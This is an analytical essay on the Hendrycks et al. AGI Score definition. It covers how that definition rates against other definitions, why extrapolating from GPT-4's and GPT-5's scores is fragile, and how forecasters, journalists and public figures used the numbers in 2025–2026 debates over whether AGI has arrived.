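*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, rates several definitions of AGI on whether independent evaluators could use them to settle a claim that AGI has arrived. Each definition gets a high, partial or low mark on five criteria. Besides the AGI Score's definition, the main ones are:

- Broad performance: a system matches or exceeds people on most mental tasks.
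- Economic value: OpenAI's charter requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.
- Levels: Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do.
- Learning efficiency: François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, asks how efficiently a system learns to do unfamiliar tasks.

| Definition | Clear test | Generality | Position on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable over time |
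|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The AGI Score's definition ties with Chollet's for the best set of marks. It gets a partial mark on autonomy because it doesn't specify whether a system may wait for instructions or must set its own goals. It also gets a partial mark on stability because graders and authors can still change the tests, the weights and the way the points combine.

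Two people could agree on everything GPT-5 can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they word the definition differently. One might argue that AI has already reached AGI because it beats well-educated adults at many mental tasks. That argument could succeed if AGI only requires doing well on a broad enough selection of tasks. The AGI Score also compares AI with a well-educated adult, but it requires AI to match that adult in every domain, so GPT-5 fails.

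J. E. Aguilera Briones alone designed the criteria, chose the definitions and rated them, and nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same ratings. A high rating also doesn't mean that a definition captures what intelligence is.

Two of the high marks look generous even by the paper's own rules. One is for the definition's test, which should get only a partial mark if important boundaries or data requirements are unclear. For 36 points of the AGI Score, graders have no more than a description and examples to guide them. The other is for the standard of comparison. The paper says the definition specifies the well-educated adult "against population norms", but Hendrycks and colleagues don't publish such norms for the speed tests or most of the fluency tests.

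With partial marks on those two criteria, the AGI Score's definition would score no higher than DeepMind's levels on any of the five, and lower on autonomy. Testing a few hundred educated adults would help considerably to justify the higher mark for the standard of comparison, and would give readers a human score to compare with GPT-5's 57%.

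## Using the percentage to forecast AGI

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an AGI Score of 27%, and its GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 57%. The score therefore rose by about one point a month over roughly 29 months. If the score kept rising at that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, and a model would reach 100% in early 2029.

That date could turn out to be right, but the two scores give little reason to expect it.

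### Three curves through the same two scores

A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit isn't evidence that progress is steady. Other curves also pass through 27% and 57%:

| What stays constant | Score in October 2026 | Reaches 95% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Points gained each month | 71% | Autumn 2028 | Early 2029 |
| Percentage growth in the score | 82% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2027 |
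| Share of the remaining gap closed each month | 67% | 2035 | Never |

The score might grow at a constant percentage rate if each model helped researchers build the next one. Progress might instead slow as the score nears 100% if developers earn the easiest points first. Both are plausible, and a third score would help to choose between them. But it would have to be accurate, because the two predictions for it, 67% and 71%, differ by less than two graders might when scoring the same model.

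Disagreement between graders also affects when the straight line reaches 100%. The date would be spring 2030 if another group had given GPT-5 52%, and spring 2028 if they had given it 62%.

Starting the line from the whole ChatGPT product of late 2023, with images and voice, instead of from GPT-4 would barely change the forecast. By the rough estimate given earlier, that product might have scored 34% to 36%. The gain would then be only 21 to 23 points, but over about 22 months instead of 29, so the line would still reach 100% in the first half of 2029. The estimate also suggests that progress came in jumps, with seven to nine points arriving within weeks as OpenAI added images and voice.

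### Where the 30 points came from, and where the other 43 are

| Domain | Points gained from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 still lacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 4 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 6 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 |
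| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 30 | 43 |

Models gained 18 of the 30 points in knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning, but they can gain only four more there because each domain is capped at ten. They gained none in storage, retrieval and speed, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points. For the total to keep rising by a point a month, models would have to start improving quickly in those three domains.

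Vision and hearing added another ten points. Much of that gain came from the model becoming able to process images and sound at all, which can happen only once.

Extending each domain separately gives a very different forecast. If every domain kept its pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5 until it reached ten points, reasoning would get there by about September 2026, hearing in spring 2027, vision in spring 2029, and working memory in late 2032. Storage, retrieval and speed would never change. The total would be about 74% in early 2029, when the straight line reaches 100%, and would stop rising at 77%.

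This forecast isn't credible either. It assumes that scores in three domains will never change because two models got the same scores in them. Faster computers could raise the speed score without any new research, and a model with working long-term memory could gain most of the ten storage points at once.

Both calculations use the same domain scores and differ only in whether the forecaster adds up the domains before or after extending the trend. That choice determines whether the forecast is that AI reaches AGI in 2029 or never does. The problem would remain even if graders agreed on every score, because gaining the same number of points can take very different amounts of research.

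### What the authors expect

Hendrycks and colleagues don't extrapolate from the two scores. Their paper's only dated forecast is that a score of 100% is "unlikely in the next year". They base it on five unsolved problems: abstract reasoning, intuitive physics, memory for locations, hallucination and continual learning.

In the detailed scores, these problems account for at most 20 of GPT-5's 43 missing points, 10 of them for storage. The other 23 include all the points it lost in speed and hearing, which Hendrycks and colleagues presumably consider easier. Their forecast was cautious, since a model could have scored 99% within the year without proving it wrong.

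Khoja and Hiscott are more specific. They divide advances in AI into three sizes:

- Business-as-usual research and engineering makes incremental improvements.
- A standard breakthrough is comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024.
- A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as pretrained transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) did.

They expect business-as-usual work to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs a standard breakthrough. Forecasting this way is much better than extrapolating the total score because it involves working out what would have to change in each domain. The evidence is uneven, though.

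The evidence for Khoja and Hiscott's forecast is strongest for visual reasoning. In the Center for AI Safety's own tests, GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial skills, and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%. People average 88.9%. On IntPhys 2, which tests intuitive physics, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott show no trend on this test and rely on the observation that progress in AI tends to raise many scores together.

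They argue that the models' remaining weakness in reasoning is mostly in perception. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a matrix test when they received the puzzles in words instead of pictures. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when he enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic. Weak perception could explain the points GPT-5 lost for induction, but it doesn't obviously explain the point it lost for card sorting.

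For hearing, they point to Sesame AI, a startup whose synthetic voices were well ahead of those from the largest AI companies. They conclude that the large companies know how to improve audio but lack interest in it. But a more natural voice could earn GPT-5 at most one of its four missing hearing points, because the other three are for the sounds within words, rhythm and musical judgement.

For storage, they cite the attention AI companies now give the problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in August 2025 that a model might update its weights while working through its context. This shows that researchers have ideas to try, but it is little help in predicting when a breakthrough will come.

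### Khoja's probabilities

The article ends with a forecast by Khoja, which the paper's other authors do not necessarily share. He gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

A model could score above 95% and still miss up to four points, so it could fail the hallucination test completely. But even with full marks everywhere else, it would need at least six of the ten points for memory storage. Khoja's 50% forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that the storage breakthrough will be made and released to the public by the end of 2028.

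The model would also have to improve on GPT-5 in speed, working memory, retrieval and vision, because GPT-5 is missing more than four points in each. If progress in these four domains and storage were independent, each would need about an 87% chance of improving enough by the end of 2028 for the overall chance to be 50%. The 80% chance by the end of 2030 would require about 96% for each.

The domains aren't independent, because better handling of images and sound would help with several of them. This makes Khoja's forecast easier to defend, but he and Hiscott don't publish a probability for each gap or explain how he combined the probabilities. A reader who doubts the 50% therefore can't tell whether they disagree with him about storage or about the other gaps.

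Khoja's even-odds date is close to autumn 2028, when the straight line passes 95%. The agreement doesn't make either forecast more reliable, because Khoja reasons from the gaps, while extending the line requires assuming that they don't matter.

In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja wrote that the latest models made him "more confident" in the forecast, but he left both probabilities unchanged and gave no new scores. If the new models had made an early date more likely, the 50% probability should have risen, so he may have meant that his reasoning had held up.

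Khoja and Hiscott accept that their definition of AGI may not match what Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, has in mind when he says AGI is about a decade away. Yet they conclude that researchers will probably meet their definition "much sooner than the decade-long timelines" of some in the field. Both forecasts could be right, because a model could score 96% in 2029 and still fall short of what Karpathy means by AGI.

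### A market with 11 traders

At least one public forecasting question depends directly on the AGI Score. In Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, people bet play money on when a model with a score above 95% will be available to customers. The answers for each year mean before that year begins, so "2029" means by the end of 2028. These were the probabilities in two copies of the page:

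| Released before | Late October 2025 | Mid-December 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 19% | 12% |
| 2028 | 26% | 19% |
| 2029 | 35% | 30% |
| 2030 | 42% | 44% |
| 2032 | 60% | 60% |
| 2035 | 70% | 70% |

Traders on Manifold were less optimistic than Khoja from the start. In December they gave a 30% chance by the end of 2028, compared with his 50%. There is no market price for the end of 2030, but it would presumably lie between 44% and 60%, well below his 80%.

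Some of the difference may come from the market's rules. Either Hendrycks and colleagues or a credible third party must score the model and announce the score within six months of the model's release. Hendrycks's team doesn't regularly grade new models, so one could deserve 97% and still not count. The prices therefore depend both on how capable traders expect AI to be and on whether they expect someone to grade it in time.

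The prices are also weak evidence because so few people set them. Only 11 people had traded by December, and a June 2026 list of Manifold markets still showed 11. The fall in the odds for 2026 and 2027 could reflect one or two people changing their minds.

In another small market, Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, traders bet on what will come first. In December 2025, they gave a 34% chance that AI would push US economic growth above 6% for two consecutive quarters before any model passed 95%. They apparently thought a very high score was more likely to come before an economic boom than after one. That would fit the authors' warning that the score doesn't directly predict automation, but the market still had only nine traders in June 2026.

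### Why other AGI dates don't apply

Larger groups of forecasters have given dates for AGI, but they were answering different questions.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Khoja | A public model scores above 95% | 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | A system passes a long Turing test and other tests, including robotics | Median of November 2030 |
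| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | A system outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, about 1,900 people have forecast when the first general AI system will appear. Their forecasts range from March 2028 to October 2036. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question, the system must reliably pass a two-hour test in which judges converse with it by text, images and audio and try to expose it as a machine.

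A model could get through those two hours and remember nothing the next day, in which case its AGI Score would be at most 90%. A system with a score of 100% could still fail the robotics requirement, because the score doesn't test physical skills. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly criticizes the Metaculus definition as too strict on robotics and too lenient on long projects and new scientific ideas.

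The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI by performance at work. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it arrives by then, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives in 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance that it arrives in 2065 or earlier.

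A system with an AGI Score of 100% might fall far short of the institute's standard, since someone can know first-year chemistry and calculus without being an excellent chemist or engineer. It could also be too expensive, because the AGI Score has no limit on cost. But a system could meet the standard with a score below 100%. If the work is good, an employer doesn't care whether the system remembered a client's instructions or looked them up in a file, but Hendrycks and colleagues would give no storage points for using the file.

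Adjusting for the definitions isn't enough to convert these dates into forecasts of a 100% score, because the forecasters differ too. 80,000 Hours suggests that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. It also reports a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political events, used the Metaculus definition and gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT came out, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts reflects later progress.

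The simplest way to get a real forecast of the AGI Score would be to ask one of these larger groups for one. The group could also forecast memory storage separately, such as when the first public model will earn six of its ten points. A model needs those six points to score above 95%, and graders could check for them with a few invented people and stories.

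## How the press and public figures used the numbers

Hendrycks announced the proposal in a thread on X on 16 October 2025. He wrote that GPT-4 was 27% "of the way to AGI" and GPT-5 was 58%, a total that was later corrected. Over the following year, reporters, analysts and one of the co-authors cited the paper in arguments about whether AGI had arrived. They often used only the total or only the one-sentence definition.

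### The announcement

The phrase "of the way to AGI" presents the score as a distance, although the score's points are not equal steps toward AGI. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting a system's cognitive profile as well as its total score. A short post has little room for ten domain scores, but there was room for "58%, with nothing for long-term memory storage".

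Still, the thread was close to the paper. According to the abstract, the scores "concretely quantify" both the progress so far and the gap that remains, so a reader who saw only the abstract could easily have gotten the same idea of the distance to AGI.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, gave a fuller account in its newsletter. It also reported 58%, but it called memory storage the "critical bottleneck" and explained how long context windows can hide the problem. The newsletter mistakenly described GPT-5 as "anticipated" two months after OpenAI had released it, so a reader might have taken 58% for a forecast.

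One subscriber commented that "you either have AGI or you don't", but added that people need some indicator of progress. The score is meant to provide both a threshold for AGI, at 100%, and an indicator of progress below it. Most of the problems in the later coverage come from using the score as an indicator of progress.

### From a preprint to a "global standard"

Journalists handled the proposal differently in three articles. The earliest was *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), published by the cybersecurity news site Red Hot Cyber. The other two, Kahn's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) and Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), appeared in Fortune and covered separate claims by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

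| Source | Date | GPT-5's total | Zero for memory storage | Description of the proposal |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | October 2025 | 58% | "Near 0%" | A framework that aims to standardise the term |
| Red Hot Cyber | 23 October 2025 | 58% | Mentioned | The "first global standard" |
| Kahn | 30 March 2026 | 57% | Not mentioned | One of several recent attempts at measurement |
| Roytburg | 9 September 2026 | None | Not mentioned | A "widely cited definition" |

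Red Hot Cyber called the AGI Score the first "global standard" when the paper proposing it had been public for about a week. The paper was a preprint, which means it was posted before other researchers had reviewed it. A standard is something that laboratories or testers have agreed to use, and they had had little time to agree. The exaggeration did have a basis in the paper, where Hendrycks and colleagues call the score "standardized". The word "first" is doubtful too, since the paper cites Google DeepMind's levels of AGI from 2023.

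The rest of the article is better than its headline. Red Hot Cyber reported the zero for long-term memory, described the uneven profile, and compared GPT-5 to a brilliant student who can't remember the lessons. But it called the measurement objective, although Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different scores. It also claimed that the study demonstrates that bigger models and more data won't be enough for human-like cognition. That may be true, but scores for two models can't demonstrate it, and the paper didn't test the effect of model size or the amount of data.

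Kahn used the corrected total and avoided calling the proposal a standard. He wrote that GPT-5 fell "far short" of a well-educated adult. He did not report that the model scored zero in one domain and full marks in two others. He mentioned uneven abilities and poor long-term memory only when describing a different framework, from Google DeepMind.

DeepMind's researchers published that framework in March 2026. Like the AGI Score, it has ten parts, but the parts are different and include attention, learning and social cognition. The researchers propose to test a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which would supply the human results that the AGI Score lacks. They suggest that an AGI would have to match the median person in all ten parts. This standard is lower in places than the AGI Score's, which requires the 90th percentile for full marks on induction. Kahn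 reports that DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities that existing benchmarks measure worst.

Kahn was responding to what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that month. Fridman asked when an AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

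Comparing GPT-5's 57% score with Huang's claim clearly shows how much two meanings of AGI can differ. The score doesn't refute Huang, because a system might build a valuable company without being able to keep a beat or remember a film. GPT-5 was also more than seven months old by then. Kahn correctly called it the most capable system that Hendrycks and colleagues had tested, but they had tested only two.

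GPT-4's score is useful because it is more specific than an earlier description of the model. Kahn recalls that Microsoft researchers wrote in March 2023 that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI, but almost any system could be called an incomplete version of something. The score of 27%, with zeros in four domains, measures how incomplete GPT-4 was on one list of abilities, and readers can dispute the individual zeros.

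### The famous names and Gary Marcus

Well-known co-authors helped give the proposal authority. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter introduced it with a list of names that included Bengio, Tegmark, Schmidt and Marcus. Kahn called the 33 authors "the Hendrycks-Bengio team", although Bengio's name comes last on the paper. The well-known names are some evidence that the definition appeals to people who disagree about much else, but they don't support any particular point awarded to GPT-5, because the paper doesn't identify who did the grading.

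Marcus has cited the paper in a public argument over whether AI already has human-level intelligence. Chen and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in early 2026 that it does. Marcus and two colleagues published a short reply there and a longer one on his blog. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who make such claims confuse success on benchmarks with general intelligence and weaken the historical meaning of AGI.

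They cite the October 2025 proposal as having "reaffirmed" that an AGI must be robust, generalise beyond curated benchmarks and resist systematic failure. They add that current systems fall short of these criteria. They don't mention the AGI Score or any of the ten domains.

The citation fits the paper only loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues use robustness to check whether a model should get a point, but none of the paper's domains measures it.

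There is also a deeper tension between the two texts over whether performance on tasks can show general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that good results "even across many tasks" aren't enough, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. They cite pigeons that learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they hadn't seen before. But under the definition Marcus co-signed, a system that solves all the listed tasks scores 100% and counts as an AGI, and a grader judges this almost entirely from behaviour.

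Marcus could reconcile the two by treating the ban on capability contortions as a rule about how a model reaches its answers, since a model can answer correctly and still be denied points under it. That defence works for memory, but the paper has no similar rule for most other domains.

### "AGI has arrived"

The argument intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, on 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived."

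The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang's post congratulated OpenAI and replied to the head of Crusoe, who had just called the data centre that Crusoe built in Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Huang said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would follow. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. By the next morning the post had more than 10 million views.

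Huang didn't define AGI, and he didn't mention the billion-dollar company again, as he had in March. According to TechSpot, he had recently called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's share price fell 2% on the next day of trading, while that of Crusoe's competitor CoreWeave rose 15%.

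The most discussed evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. Astra scored 99.9% with software OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, and 62.7% with the standard software of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI.

A result like this is relevant to the reasoning part of the AGI Score, where GPT-5 fell three points short of full marks. If Astra matched GPT-5 everywhere else, a perfect result could raise the total from 57% to 60% at most. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also raises the question of what counts as part of the system.

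Several critics asked for details that the October 2025 proposal tries to supply. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless until someone specifies which humans, at what, and with what tools and memory. Hendrycks and colleagues specify a well-educated adult and ten domains, but they only partly address tools and memory because they give no general rule on tools. Johnson also believed no definition was stable enough to judge Astra against.

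In the same article, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra fails at. The AGI Score covers many abilities that could qualify, such as remembering a new classmate's name the next day. But neither researcher mentioned the definition or its score, and The Next Web wrote that AGI has "no independent test". As of August, the authors' latest published score was still GPT-5's.

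### Did Marcus change his definition?

*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the research company Forrester, criticised both Huang and Marcus. It said that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement, and that Marcus had helped to write a definition and then "shifted the debate" to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI.

The order of events doesn't support this, because Marcus made the bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at the end of 2024, about ten months before the definition came out. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, they agreed that Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if AI could do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and that Brundage would give $20,000 if it couldn't.

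Forrester is right about how hard some of the tasks are. They include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post had already objected that these three go beyond AGI. Only seven tasks remain without them, so an AI has to do at least one of the three to reach eight. The AGI Score gives full marks for writing to a model that gets 4 out of 6 on a GRE essay. A model could score 100% without completing eight of the tasks, in which case Brundage would still lose his $20,000.

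The two men didn't hide that the bet was about more than AGI. They took the tasks from two earlier essays by Marcus, one with criteria for AGI and the other with criteria for intelligence "on par with leading humans".

A fairer version of Forrester's complaint would address Marcus's first reaction to Astra in September 2026, which a user called gleem quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI* on Physics Forums. Marcus called the model "pretty impressive" and felt vindicated that it builds symbolic models of the world, which he had long recommended. He pointed to the ten tasks of the bet to show what was still missing. He had just complained that Huang offered no definition, and he could have used the one he had signed, which sets a lower bar and includes pass marks.

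Roytburg's article mixes up the two standards. She quotes the phrase about a well-educated adult without naming the paper it comes from, and says that Marcus and Brundage created their list "to make that tangible". She then offers an Oscar-calibre screenplay as an example of what a well-educated adult can write. Hardly any well-educated adults can write one, so a reader would conclude that the October 2025 definition sets a far higher standard than it does.

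She also quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who said that "by that standard" AI had absolutely not reached AGI. His example was moving old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, which took three hours of supervision. He used GPT-5.6, though, not Astra.

Forrester's own August 2025 definition of AGI requires software that learns new skills, collaborates, and builds tools. Its analysts found Astra good at building tools, barely over the threshold for learning, and weak at collaboration. They still declared that AGI had arrived, at the first of four stages, where a system works well "within a specific domain" under close supervision. That is a strange use of "general", and it would leave out the breadth that the AGI Score rewards most.

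Their reservation about learning is more informative than the label. They wrote that Astra taught itself during the ARC-AGI-3 games, but that "the learning dies with the run". If Astra also forgets stories, names and preferences when a run ends, it would score zero for memory storage and fall short of the October 2025 definition of AGI, whatever it scored in the other nine domains.
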